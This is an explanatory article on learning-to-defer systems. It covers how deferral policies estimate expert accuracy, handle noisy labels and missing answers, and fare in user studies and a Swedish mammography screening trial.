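For each expert, the best policy finds the information source, if any, that gives the lowest total of error rate and penalty for using the source. It then chooses the expert with the lowest total. Suppose one expert is wrong 20 percent of the time alone and 8 percent with the patient's history, while another is wrong 15 percent of the time alone and 14 percent with it. If using the history adds a penalty of 0.05, the first expert's lowest total is 0.13, with the history, and the second's is 0.15, without it. The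 system should send the history to the first expert, although the second is more accurate without it.

The researchers proved that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source, can fail. In their example, one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice. But one version of the product loss in effect compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second expert, because the first expert's high loss with advice counts against it even though nobody would use that option.

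The alternative method uses one expert answering without advice as a reference. For every other combination of expert and source, the system estimates the error rate separately for cases where the reference is right and where it is wrong. If those rates are 10 and 60 percent, and the reference is wrong 20 percent of the time, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20 percent. Every training record includes the reference's answer, so a record without a paid source still helps estimate how often the reference is wrong.

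The method is consistent. Three experts and four sources give 15 combinations. With a suitable weight on the reference term, the policy's excess cost is then at most √(15 × *e*), where *e* is how far the training loss is above its minimum. If *e* is 0.0002, the limit is about 0.055, equivalent to 5.5 extra errors per 100 cases.

The researchers tested the method on checking factual claims, where the sources were retrieved passages, and on detecting fraud, where they were details such as payment or device data. The method had the lowest average cost at every advice fee they tried, but by small margins. At one of the fees for each task, its average cost on claims was 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard deferral loss over all the combinations, and on fraud it was 0.253 against 0.258.

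Buying one source per record for many training records was usually better than buying all four sources for fewer records. With 8,000 purchases on the fraud task, the cost was 0.256 with one source per record and 0.263 with all four. All these scores may be slightly optimistic because they come from the same development data the researchers used to choose the reference expert. The experts were again models, and a person might ignore the extra information or rely on it too much.

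### What combination costs

Combining answers requires knowing more about the expert than deferring does. A deferral policy needs one number for each input, the expert's chance of being right. Combining uses a confusion matrix, which for 200 species contains 39,800 separate numbers, and many pairs of species will never appear in the expert's past answers. A yes-or-no concept needs only two numbers, but combining helps least there. Rough estimates can be enough, and Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled examples on their ten-class task. But a wrong estimate leads to wrong decisions. If the system in the first example is set to treat the expert as 80 percent accurate when she is really 60 percent accurate, it answers B although A is more likely.

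Combining the answers also makes it less clear who is responsible for the decision. Under deferral, a hospital can trace a mistaken diagnosis to either the model or the expert. But in the bear example, the person said "dog" and the combined system output "bear". An expert may reasonably object to having her name on an answer that the system changed. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that people who can't see how a system uses their answers may lose trust and autonomy and eventually stop engaging. A less engaged expert would also make different mistakes from the ones the system learned to correct.

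Recording the expert's original answer next to the final one would at least show where the system overruled her. Giving her extra information before she answers avoids overruling her, because her own answer is then the final one.

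## What if little is known about the expert, or the reference labels are wrong?

To decide when to defer to an expert or how to combine her answers with the model's, the system estimates her accuracy by comparing her past answers with reference labels. This estimate is imprecise if she has given few answers. If the reference labels are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more answers does not remove the bias.

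### How many answers are enough?

An expert who is right 80 percent of the time rarely gets exactly 80 percent of a sample right. On *n* randomly chosen questions, her score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and about 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of her true accuracy. If a model is right 75 percent of the time, the system would wrongly stop asking her whenever she scored below 75 percent. The last column below shows how often that would happen.

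| Answers | 95% margin | Chance that she seems worse than the model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 22% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 9% |
| 400 | ±4 points | under 1% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, and a policy needs many accuracy estimates. If it distinguishes 112 concepts and five kinds of photograph, such as sharp, blurred and partly hidden ones, it needs 560 estimates. At 400 answers each, that takes 224,000 answers, or 2,000 completed checklists if the five kinds are equally common. If one kind makes up only 2 percent of photographs, the expert would have to complete 20,000 checklists to give enough answers for it. A neural network can work with fewer answers because it gives similar accuracy estimates for similar photographs, but those estimates are wrong where her accuracy on similar photographs differs.

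Sometimes a rough estimate of the expert's accuracy is enough. If the model is right half the time, 25 answers will almost always show that the expert who is right 80 percent of the time is better. But if the model is right 97 percent of the time, as it is on the average bird concept, 25 answers are of very little use. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time is not worth asking, yet she would get all 25 right in 28 percent of samples.

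Adding an expert's older answers to the sample helps only if the expert's performance has not changed since then. The specificity of the radiologists reading mammograms fell by 11 points over a morning, and a sample of 25 cases is too small to detect a drop of that size reliably.

### Choosing which answers to collect

A system for diagnosing pneumonia might move to a new hospital, where the radiologists have not read any of its training x-rays. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that reference labels are often plentiful when expert answers are scarce. The model can then learn from every labelled x-ray, and only the deferral policy has to learn from the few that the new radiologists have read.

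They tested this with the simulated CIFAR-10 expert who knows five of the ten classes. When the expert had given answers for only a minority of the images, training the model first and then the policy worked better than joint training. Starting joint training from a model already trained on all the labelled images narrowed the gap but did not close it. Joint training did better in the earlier test with 2,000 images, but there the reference labels were as scarce as the expert's answers.

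The system can also choose which questions to put to the expert. The algorithm that Charusaie and colleagues propose, called Disagreement on Disagreements, works like this:

1. Start with a set of possible rules for where the expert's answer differs from the reference label.
2. Find the cases on which the remaining rules make different predictions.
3. Ask the expert about some of those cases, and discard every rule that her answers contradict.
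4. After enough rounds, use a remaining rule to predict where she would be right on the other cases, and train the model and policy on these predictions.

For example, an expert might be right about every photograph whose blur, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some unknown threshold. If she is right at 0.4 and wrong at 0.7, the threshold lies between them, and only photographs in that range are worth asking about. The system could locate the threshold to within a thousandth in ten questions by always asking about the middle of the range. The algorithm instead picks at random within the range, which is a little slower.

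The researchers proved that the number of expert answers needed grows with log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the acceptable error. With randomly chosen questions, their bound grows roughly with 1/*ε*². Reducing the error from 10 to 1 percent therefore takes about twice as many answers, rather than about a hundred times as many. In a simulation with a single threshold, the algorithm reached a similar error with fewer expert answers than either joint or two-stage training.

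The proof requires that some model and policy together make no errors, and that the expert's mistakes follow a rule without exceptions. An expert who is right on 90 percent of sharp photographs and 60 percent of blurred ones does not follow such a rule, and a single mistake on a sharp photograph could eliminate the best description of her. A practical version would have to lower the probability of a contradicted rule instead of discarding it. Her answers are also a poor measure of her average accuracy, because they come mostly from borderline cases.

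### Filling in missing answers and sharing the work

When there are several experts, each has usually answered only some of the training cases. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) train one network per expert to predict that expert's answers, and another network, the gate, to choose who decides each case. They train the networks with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates the missing answers and who should have decided each case, and the second retrains the networks on both the real and estimated answers.

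The estimate of a missing answer depends on the expert's other answers and on the reference label. The more the gate relies on an expert for a case, the more the estimate moves towards the reference label. This could become circular, because the system may credit such an expert with right answers she never gave.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with a simple one that chooses, for each training case, only among the people who answered it. The scores are team accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

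| Images and experts | Answers missing | Simple method | With estimated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated | None | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| | 30% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| | 70% | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| Colon tissue, 2 people | None | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| | 30% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| | 70% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Mouse bone, 8 people | None | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| | 30% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| | 70% | 81.3% | 83.1% |

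When 70 percent of the answers were missing on CIFAR-100, the method recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the simple method lost. An older approach fills in the missing answers first and then trains the policy as if they were real. It did worse than the simple method here, probably because the policy could not correct mistakes in the filled-in answers.

Surprisingly, both methods did better on the mouse-bone images when some answers were missing than when the answers were complete. The researchers attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers, the simple method favoured the person who had scored highest in training, but that score was a poor guide to performance on the test images.

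Relying on the expert who seems best can also overload that person. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Their method lets a designer set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the model. Between the two training steps, it makes the smallest change to the assignments that satisfies these limits, and the gate then learns from the adjusted assignments.

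An experiment on the colon images tested this with three people, who were right 91, 87 and 99 percent of the time, while the model decided about a quarter of the cases. Without limits, the best expert received 46 percent of all cases and the team was right on 97.4 percent. When the work was divided evenly, the best expert received 26 percent and team accuracy fell to 96.4 percent. On the mouse-bone images, dividing the work evenly raised accuracy, because the system relied less on an unreliable estimate of who was best. But the method trains a network for each person, so it needs more computation as the number of experts grows.

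### An expert the system has never seen

A hospital can't retrain its system whenever a substitute doctor arrives. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a policy on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few example answers. The substitute might provide these answers by diagnosing some old cases before a shift.

A small network turns each example (the input, the reference label and the expert's answer) into a list of numbers. It averages these lists and gives the average to the policy along with the current case. A second version weights the examples by their similarity to the current case. When the system classifies a picture of a car, for example, the expert's answers on other cars count most. Neither version needs retraining for a new expert.

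In one demonstration, two groups of points were easy to classify. A third was an even mixture of two classes, so the model could only guess. The three simulated experts were right 1, 80 and 95 percent of the time. A policy trained for the average expert deferred the same cases to everyone, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. With 60 example answers, the adaptive policy deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole third group to the best.

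Tailor and colleagues also used photographs and traffic signs, with 50 examples per expert, and skin lesions, with 140. Half the experts at test time were new. Each simulated expert labeled certain classes perfectly and was less reliable on the others. The adaptive policy had the clearest advantage when the experts differed most, and little when they were nearly alike.

Fifty examples are enough here because each expert's accuracy differs so much between classes. With ten classes, the policy gets about five answers per class. In the most varied group, an expert was right only 19 percent of the time outside her own class, so she would almost never get all five right in another class. Someone as accurate as CIFAR-10's human annotators, at 91 percent on cats and 98 percent on horses, would get all ten answers on those two classes right more than half the time, and those answers would give the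 policy no evidence of a difference in accuracy.

If a new expert has given no examples, the policy leaves nearly 99 percent of decisions to the model. This is cautious, but it could waste a good expert's help. The method reduces how much each new expert must provide, but *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that the initial training still requires a large body of answers from many other experts.

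### Learning while the system is in use

Experts can also change, leave or join after training. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that keeps learning from its own decisions. In each round, the system receives a case and a list of available experts, and either answers or defers to one of them. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right. The feedback doesn't include the correct label when the system's own answer is wrong, and it never includes what the other experts would have said.

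An expert who makes a few early mistakes may therefore never get another chance. To prevent this, the system sometimes chooses at random among all its options. The probability that it does so in round *t* is *t*^(−1/3), capped at one half, so it falls to 10 percent by round 1,000 and 1 percent by round 1,000,000.

Because the system rarely chooses some experts, it gives more weight to the results it gets from them. With four classes and three experts, there are seven options. In round 1,000, an expert whom the system would choose only at random has a 1 in 70 chance of being chosen, so her result counts 70 times. This makes the estimates right on average, though a single result can change them a lot. When an expert is absent, the system leaves her out of the comparison.

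Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the training loss, the system's expected penalty over *T* rounds exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by an amount that grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per round falls tenfold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. A large online platform could feasibly run that many rounds, but a hospital department would take a long time. If an expert's strengths shift in a way that no fixed linear rule can capture, the system could satisfy the bound and still make many mistakes.

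An experiment tested the method on 100,000 news articles covering four topics. Each of three simulated experts knew two topics and guessed on the others. Over time, the experts' availability changed, and so did the topics they knew. For example, the first expert moved from topics 1 and 2 to topics 3 and 4. The experts the system consulted remained highly accurate on the articles it gave them, and overall accuracy rose during the change. The experiment used a different update rule from the one in the proof.

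Choosing at random sends some cases to an option that currently seems worse. In medicine, it may be safer to ask an additional expert for an answer that nobody acts on. This takes the expert's time but still shows whether she has improved.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All these methods score the expert against reference labels. On a yes-or-no question, she agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If her accuracy is *a*, the references' accuracy is *r* and their errors are independent, then

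apparent accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

Suppose an expert and the reference labels are each right 90 percent of the time. They agree in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of cases, so the expert seems to be only 82 percent accurate.

| Expert's true accuracy | Apparent accuracy if 90% of references are right | If 75% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |
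| 100% | 90% | 75% |

The model's apparent accuracy moves towards 50 percent in the same way if its errors are also independent of the references' errors. The better of the two still looks better, so the policy doesn't change when the deferral cost λ is zero. When λ is positive, the policy can change, because the gap between the two accuracies shrinks and λ stays the same. Suppose the expert is right 90 percent of the time, the model is right 80 percent of the time, and λ is 0.09. The system should ask, because 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 is more than 0.80. If the references are only 90 percent accurate, the expert appears to be right 82 percent of the time and the model 74 percent. The system then doesn't ask, because 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73 is less than 0.74.

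When the expert's time is limited, wrong reference labels can also make the system prioritize the wrong cases. On hard cases where only 75 percent of the labels are right, a true 20-point advantage for the expert looks like 10 points. On easier cases where 98 percent are right, a 12-point advantage looks like 11.5. The system would send her the easier cases, though she could prevent more errors on the hard ones.

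Systematic errors do more damage because the model can learn them. Suppose 100 photographs show young birds with brown wings, but all are labelled "black wings" because the labels were assigned by species. The model learns to answer "black" for all 100, while the expert answers "brown" for 90 and "black" for 10. Judged by the labels, the model is right on all 100 and the expert on 10, when in fact the model is right on none and the expert on 90. More photographs labelled the same way will strengthen the mistake.

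If the people who supplied the reference labels make the same mistakes as the expert, she will seem more accurate than she is. Suppose she and the reference labels are both wrong on the same 10 percent of cases, so she appears perfect. A model that is 95 percent accurate, and whose errors are independent of theirs, appears only 86 percent accurate. If asking her carries no penalty, the system hands her every case. Its measured accuracy rises from 86 to 100 percent, while its true accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent. Testing the system on new cases would not reveal the problem if the same people labelled them.

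When the accuracy of the references is known and the errors are independent, it is possible to correct for them:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1)

For the first example, the correction gives (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 90 percent. With 400 answers, it also widens the margin of error from about 3.8 to 4.7 points. For the expert who makes the same errors as the references, it gives 112.5 percent, an impossible result that would show the errors are not independent. If fewer errors were shared, the result could be believable but still too high.

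Agreement alone can't show whether the expert or the references are wrong, since 82 percent agreement also fits an expert who is 82 percent accurate and perfect references. Someone has to check a sample of the references against better evidence, such as a biopsy or a later scan. Collecting several labels per case can also help. If three annotators are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97 percent of the time, and an expert who is 90 percent accurate appears 88 percent accurate when compared with it. But a majority vote does not correct errors that most of the annotators share. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) proposes a deferral method for training data with several noisy annotations.

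### Training on mislabelled concepts

Wrong concept labels also make the model itself worse. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that 12 percent of the animal images in a widely used test set have the wrong class label, and they expect concept labels to be wrong more often. Training can add further errors, because programs often crop images at random to add variety, and a crop may cut off a bird's tail but leave the label "striped tail" in place.

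Their remedy, concept preference optimisation, assumes only that the recorded label is better than one drawn at random using the model's current probabilities. For each concept, training draws a "yes" or "no" in this way and moves the model towards the recorded label only if the two differ.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, pushes the model toward that label with a strength of 1 − *p*. The new method does this only when the draw differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so its average push is (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, that is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The researchers proved that wrong labels therefore distort the updates less. This proof supports the method less than its results do, because the updates from correct labels shrink as well. At *p* = 0.9, where the label is probably correct, the push falls from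 0.1 to 0.01, while at *p* = 0.1, where it is probably wrong, the push falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

The most realistic test flipped bird concept labels at rates that depended on how sure the original annotators had been, from 10 percent of the most confident labels to 40 percent of the least confident. The table shows how often each model identified the right species.

| Model | Training loss | Original labels | With flipped labels |
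|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Usual | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Preference | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Concept embedding model | Usual | 80.0% | 70.4% |
| Concept embedding model | Preference | 80.7% | 75.7% |

For the ordinary concept bottleneck model, most of the 6-point advantage existed before the researchers flipped any labels. Some of it may reflect errors already in the bird data. Some may also come from replacing a quarter of the concept predictions with their recorded values during training, which Penaloza and colleagues report doing for the preference-trained models but not for the ordinary one. The concept embedding model gives clearer evidence of resistance to noise, since it dropped 5 points with the new loss and almost 10 with the usual one.

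They also flipped 10 to 40 percent of all concept labels at random in the bird, animal and face datasets. Models trained with the new loss generally lost less accuracy and still improved when a simulated expert corrected their concepts, though the corrections helped less at 40 percent noise.

All these tests assume that the final labels are correct and use models whose two stages were trained jointly, so the correct species label could help offset a wrong concept label. A deferring concept bottleneck model would not get this benefit because it trains its concept predictors independently. The new loss also doesn't change how the system scores the expert, who would still lose credit for a right answer when the recorded concept is wrong.

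The new loss also affects the confidence that a deferral policy relies on. For one photograph of a bird with white underparts, the model trained with the usual loss gave a 100 percent probability that they were white, and the preference-trained model gave 71 percent. When the researchers covered the underparts, the probability fell to 1 percent for the first model and 53 percent for the second. A deferral policy using the second model would be right to ask an expert about the covered bird, because 53 percent is close to even.

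But it may also ask too often. If 90 of 100 similar photographs have the label "white", a model trained with the usual loss settles at 90 percent confidence in that label. With the new loss, by the researchers' formula for the average push, its confidence *p* settles at 75 percent, where 90 × (1 − *p*)² = 10 × *p*². A system that treated 75 percent as its chance of being right would defer to an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, although its own answer matches 90 percent of the labels. A designer would need to recalibrate the model before using it for deferral.

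An expert's corrections could later serve as new concept labels. Penaloza and colleagues simulated this by training a model on a quarter of the bird data and then updating it with only the concept labels from the rest. With the basic version of their loss, more concept labels led to worse results, apparently because the concept predictions drifted away from what the second stage had learned to use. Keeping the updated model close to the previous one prevented this. However, the new labels came from the data set, not from a fallible expert. If a system scored an expert against labels she had supplied herself, she would appear perfect, so the labels used to measure her accuracy have to come from someone else.

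## Do real people behave as the trained policies assume?

A deferral policy learns how accurate an expert is from her past answers, which she usually gave without any AI involved. Using that estimate assumes that she will be just as accurate when the system sends her similar cases. For this to hold, her accuracy on a case can't depend on whether a machine asked her, what information came with the question or how many other cases she received. Real people may not meet this condition, though simulated experts do automatically, because a program generates their answers at fixed rates of accuracy.

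### When people correct concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which people could use sliders to change a concept bottleneck model's values. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70 percent of the photographs correctly.

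Seven of the doctors made 93 changes in total. These generally made the concept values more accurate or left them about as accurate, but final decisions barely improved. Doctors who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who did not. The study could have missed a real benefit because it had so few doctors and they chose for themselves whether to use the sliders.

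Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors and the model relied on different concepts. In 45 of the changes, the doctor moved a slider only part of the way or changed the same concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would react. A system that treated every slider movement as an expert's answer would therefore underestimate some experts. Deferral avoids this by asking a direct question.

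In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. One model recommended the right move 99 percent of the time and another 81 percent. Seeing the concept predictions, such as the total value of the player's cards, helped people choose the right move. With the better model, they were right 91 percent of the time when they saw the concept predictions and 85 percent when they didn't. With the worse model, the figures were 81 and 78 percent.

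Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. With the worse model, players who used the sliders did somewhat better than those who did not. With the better model they did no better, which makes sense because that model got nearly every concept right.

The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, but it was right only 70 percent of the time, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. Because every doctor saw the model's prediction, the study can't show whether they made those mistakes by following it or because they found the same photographs difficult.

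### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, separated these possibilities by varying what people saw. They recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their system deferred about 1 percent of photographs, and each participant judged 80 of these. For some photographs, participants also saw a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

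| Accuracy on deferred photographs | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the researchers' reported averages. The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. The researchers did not test that explanation.

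Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, because wrong predictions lowered it by 8.7 points while correct ones raised it by only 5.1. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it classified correctly, so correct predictions had less room to help. The best design in this task was to tell people that the model had deferred to them and hide its prediction.

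Volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these photographs were right about 96 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent here. Most of that gap is probably because the photographs here were harder, with animals that may be distant or partly hidden. That fits the policy's assumption, because a good estimate of *H*(*x*), the expert's chance of being right on a particular input, would already be lower for such photographs. But the message and the prediction changed people's accuracy on the *same* photographs, which contradicts the assumption.

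Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no clear effect of telling people about the delegation. They delegated distorted photographs of everyday objects using the method of Raghu and colleagues, which separately estimates the model's and the human's chances of being right. They then randomly divided 196 people into three groups, and each person classified 20 photographs.

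| Group | Photographs | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Told that an AI had delegated the photographs | Delegated | 84.5% |
| Not told | Delegated | 83.7% |
| Working alone | Random selection | 67.1% |

The model alone would have been right on only 60 percent of the delegated photographs, so the policy had delegated photographs on which people were much more accurate. The team was right 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the model alone. These figures imply that the system delegated about 17 percent of the photographs.

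People who received delegated photographs were also more satisfied and more confident in their ability. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that this confidence helped them perform better. But they were also given photographs that suited them, which could have raised both their confidence and their accuracy. Comparing the first two groups is a fairer test of delegation itself, because they saw the same kind of photographs. Their scores differed by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the groups were of similar size, so a benefit as large as the one in the Serengeti study remains possible.

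Who decides to hand over a case may also matter. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that combined performance improved when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

### Deferring only part of a case

A deferring concept bottleneck model might ask an expert about five concepts while showing its own values for the other 107. The closest test of this is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), which studied 259 clinicians deciding how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which need different treatments.

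Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the clinicians were randomly split into two groups. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold. The researchers withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so the results do not depend on how well a real policy would choose. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

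| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong AI predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second and third columns of percentages are false positive and false negative rates. Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments caused by wrong predictions, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. The overall drop from 62 to 55 percent was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

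When the AI's output left out a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that an omission did not mean this. The conditions in the output may also have come to mind more easily. If people respond to concept questions in the same way, a birder who sees a list of features the model has already identified might be too quick to answer "no" about the rest.

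The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Missed treatments rose by almost as much in the group that saw wrong predictions. However, the rise under deferral was only 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. This suggests training might help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

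A policy that uses a single accuracy figure for each expert would handle this change badly. Suppose deferral raises missed treatments by 11 points and unneeded treatments by 1 point. If 80 percent of the deferred patients have the condition, accuracy falls by 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9 points. If only 20 percent have it, accuracy falls by 3 points. The policy therefore needs separate error rates for patients with and without the condition.

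### Receiving too many cases of one kind

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. If a model has trouble with one class, the expert may receive many examples of it in a row. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this with 226 participants, who made 33,900 decisions. Participants who received a heavily unbalanced set of cases were less accurate overall than those who received a more balanced one.

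An unusual mix of cases can also change which mistakes people make in cancer screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Other radiologists had read the same mammograms during routine screening, where cancer is rare. In both settings, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that looked suspicious.

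| Setting | Cancers found, out of 379 | False alarms, out of 379 healthy women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 232 | 6 | 80% |
| List with 50% cancers | 307 | 124 | 74% |
| The same list, with AI support | 284 | 53 | 80% |

Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the study. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed and became quicker to suspect it. It may also have mattered that the original radiologists had access to patients' biopsy history and reported symptoms, while the study radiologists did not.

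The study radiologists found 75 more cancers but raised 118 more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell. This is still an improvement if missing a cancer does much more harm than a false alarm. A deferral policy that counts every error equally would send the radiologists fewer cases because of their lower accuracy.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The strongest medical evidence comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In one group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

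With AI support, screening needed 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but chance could explain the difference.

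The AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The score estimated the risk of cancer, not the chance that a radiologist would make a mistake, and the same rule applied to all 16 radiologists. A policy that modelled each radiologist's errors might assign a second radiologist to a mammogram with a score of 8 if the first often missed cancers in dense tissue. It might also assign only one radiologist to a mammogram with a score of 10 if the tumour was obvious.

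The trial therefore supports using AI to allocate radiologists' time, but does not test learned deferral. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating readings, because radiologists saw the risk scores and the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

Its great advantage is that it measured results with radiologists using the system, so the results already include any changes in their behaviour. These radiologists did not raise more false alarms, unlike those who read the list in which 50 percent of the cases were cancers. One reason may be that cancer was still uncommon even among high-risk mammograms. If all 338 detected cancers had scored 10, they would have made up only about 6 percent of the mammograms with that score.

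### When an expert's accuracy depends on the policy

In an earlier example, a model was right on 71 percent of the hard half of the cases. Giving those cases to an expert who is right 80 percent of the time raised overall accuracy from 85 to 89.5 percent. But if her accuracy dropped to 68 percent when she received only hard cases, the team would be right on 83.5 percent, less than the model alone. The model should then keep the hard cases, even if there is no penalty for asking her.

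The remedy depends on why her accuracy is 68 percent. If 80 percent was her average over all cases and she was always worse on hard ones, the policy needs a better estimate of *H*(*x*), which can be computed from her old answers. If she used to get 80 percent of the *same* hard cases right when they came mixed with easy ones, *H*(*x*) itself has changed, and the change can't be detected from her old answers, however many there are.

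A change of this kind also breaks the argument for deciding each case separately, because asking her one more question can make her other answers worse. Suppose there are 50 hard cases, and each one the system sends lowers her accuracy on all of them by 0.24 percentage points, so that sending all 50 lowers it from 80 percent to 68 percent.

| Hard cases sent to the expert | Her accuracy | Extra correct answers compared with the model alone |
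|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.6% | 0.7 |
| 19 | 75.4% | 0.8 |
| 37 | 71.1% | almost 0 |
| 50 | 68.0% | −1.5 |

The system does best by sending her 19 cases. If it kept sending cases as long as she was more accurate than the model, it would stop at 37 and lose nearly all of the benefit. To find the best number, the policy has to estimate how her accuracy changes with her workload and choose all the questions together.

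*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models fatigue by treating an expert's accuracy as a function of her workload, based on psychological research. Its method uses her current state to decide whether to defer to her. A full model of her accuracy would also have to include the mix of cases and what she sees on the screen.

A system could instead try to prevent the drop by mixing in some easy cases. If adding 10 easy cases to the 50 hard ones restored her accuracy to 80 percent, and the system kept the model's answers for those 10, the team would again be right 89.5 percent of the time. That is 4.5 fewer errors per 100 cases than the model alone, but the system would have to ask 60 questions, which is worthwhile only if the deferral cost λ is below 0.075. These studies did not test whether adding easy cases would restore accuracy.

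In either case, the designer needs answers that the expert gave while using the system, with the same messages, workload and mix of cases. With a hundred such answers, the estimate of her accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points. That many answers are enough to notice a drop from 80 to 68 percent, but not to tell whether she is still more accurate than a model that is right 71 percent of the time. To find out whether the cases or the deferral caused the drop, the designer could randomly assign some of the same kinds of hard cases to an ordinary mixed list and compare her accuracy on them with her accuracy on the deferred cases.
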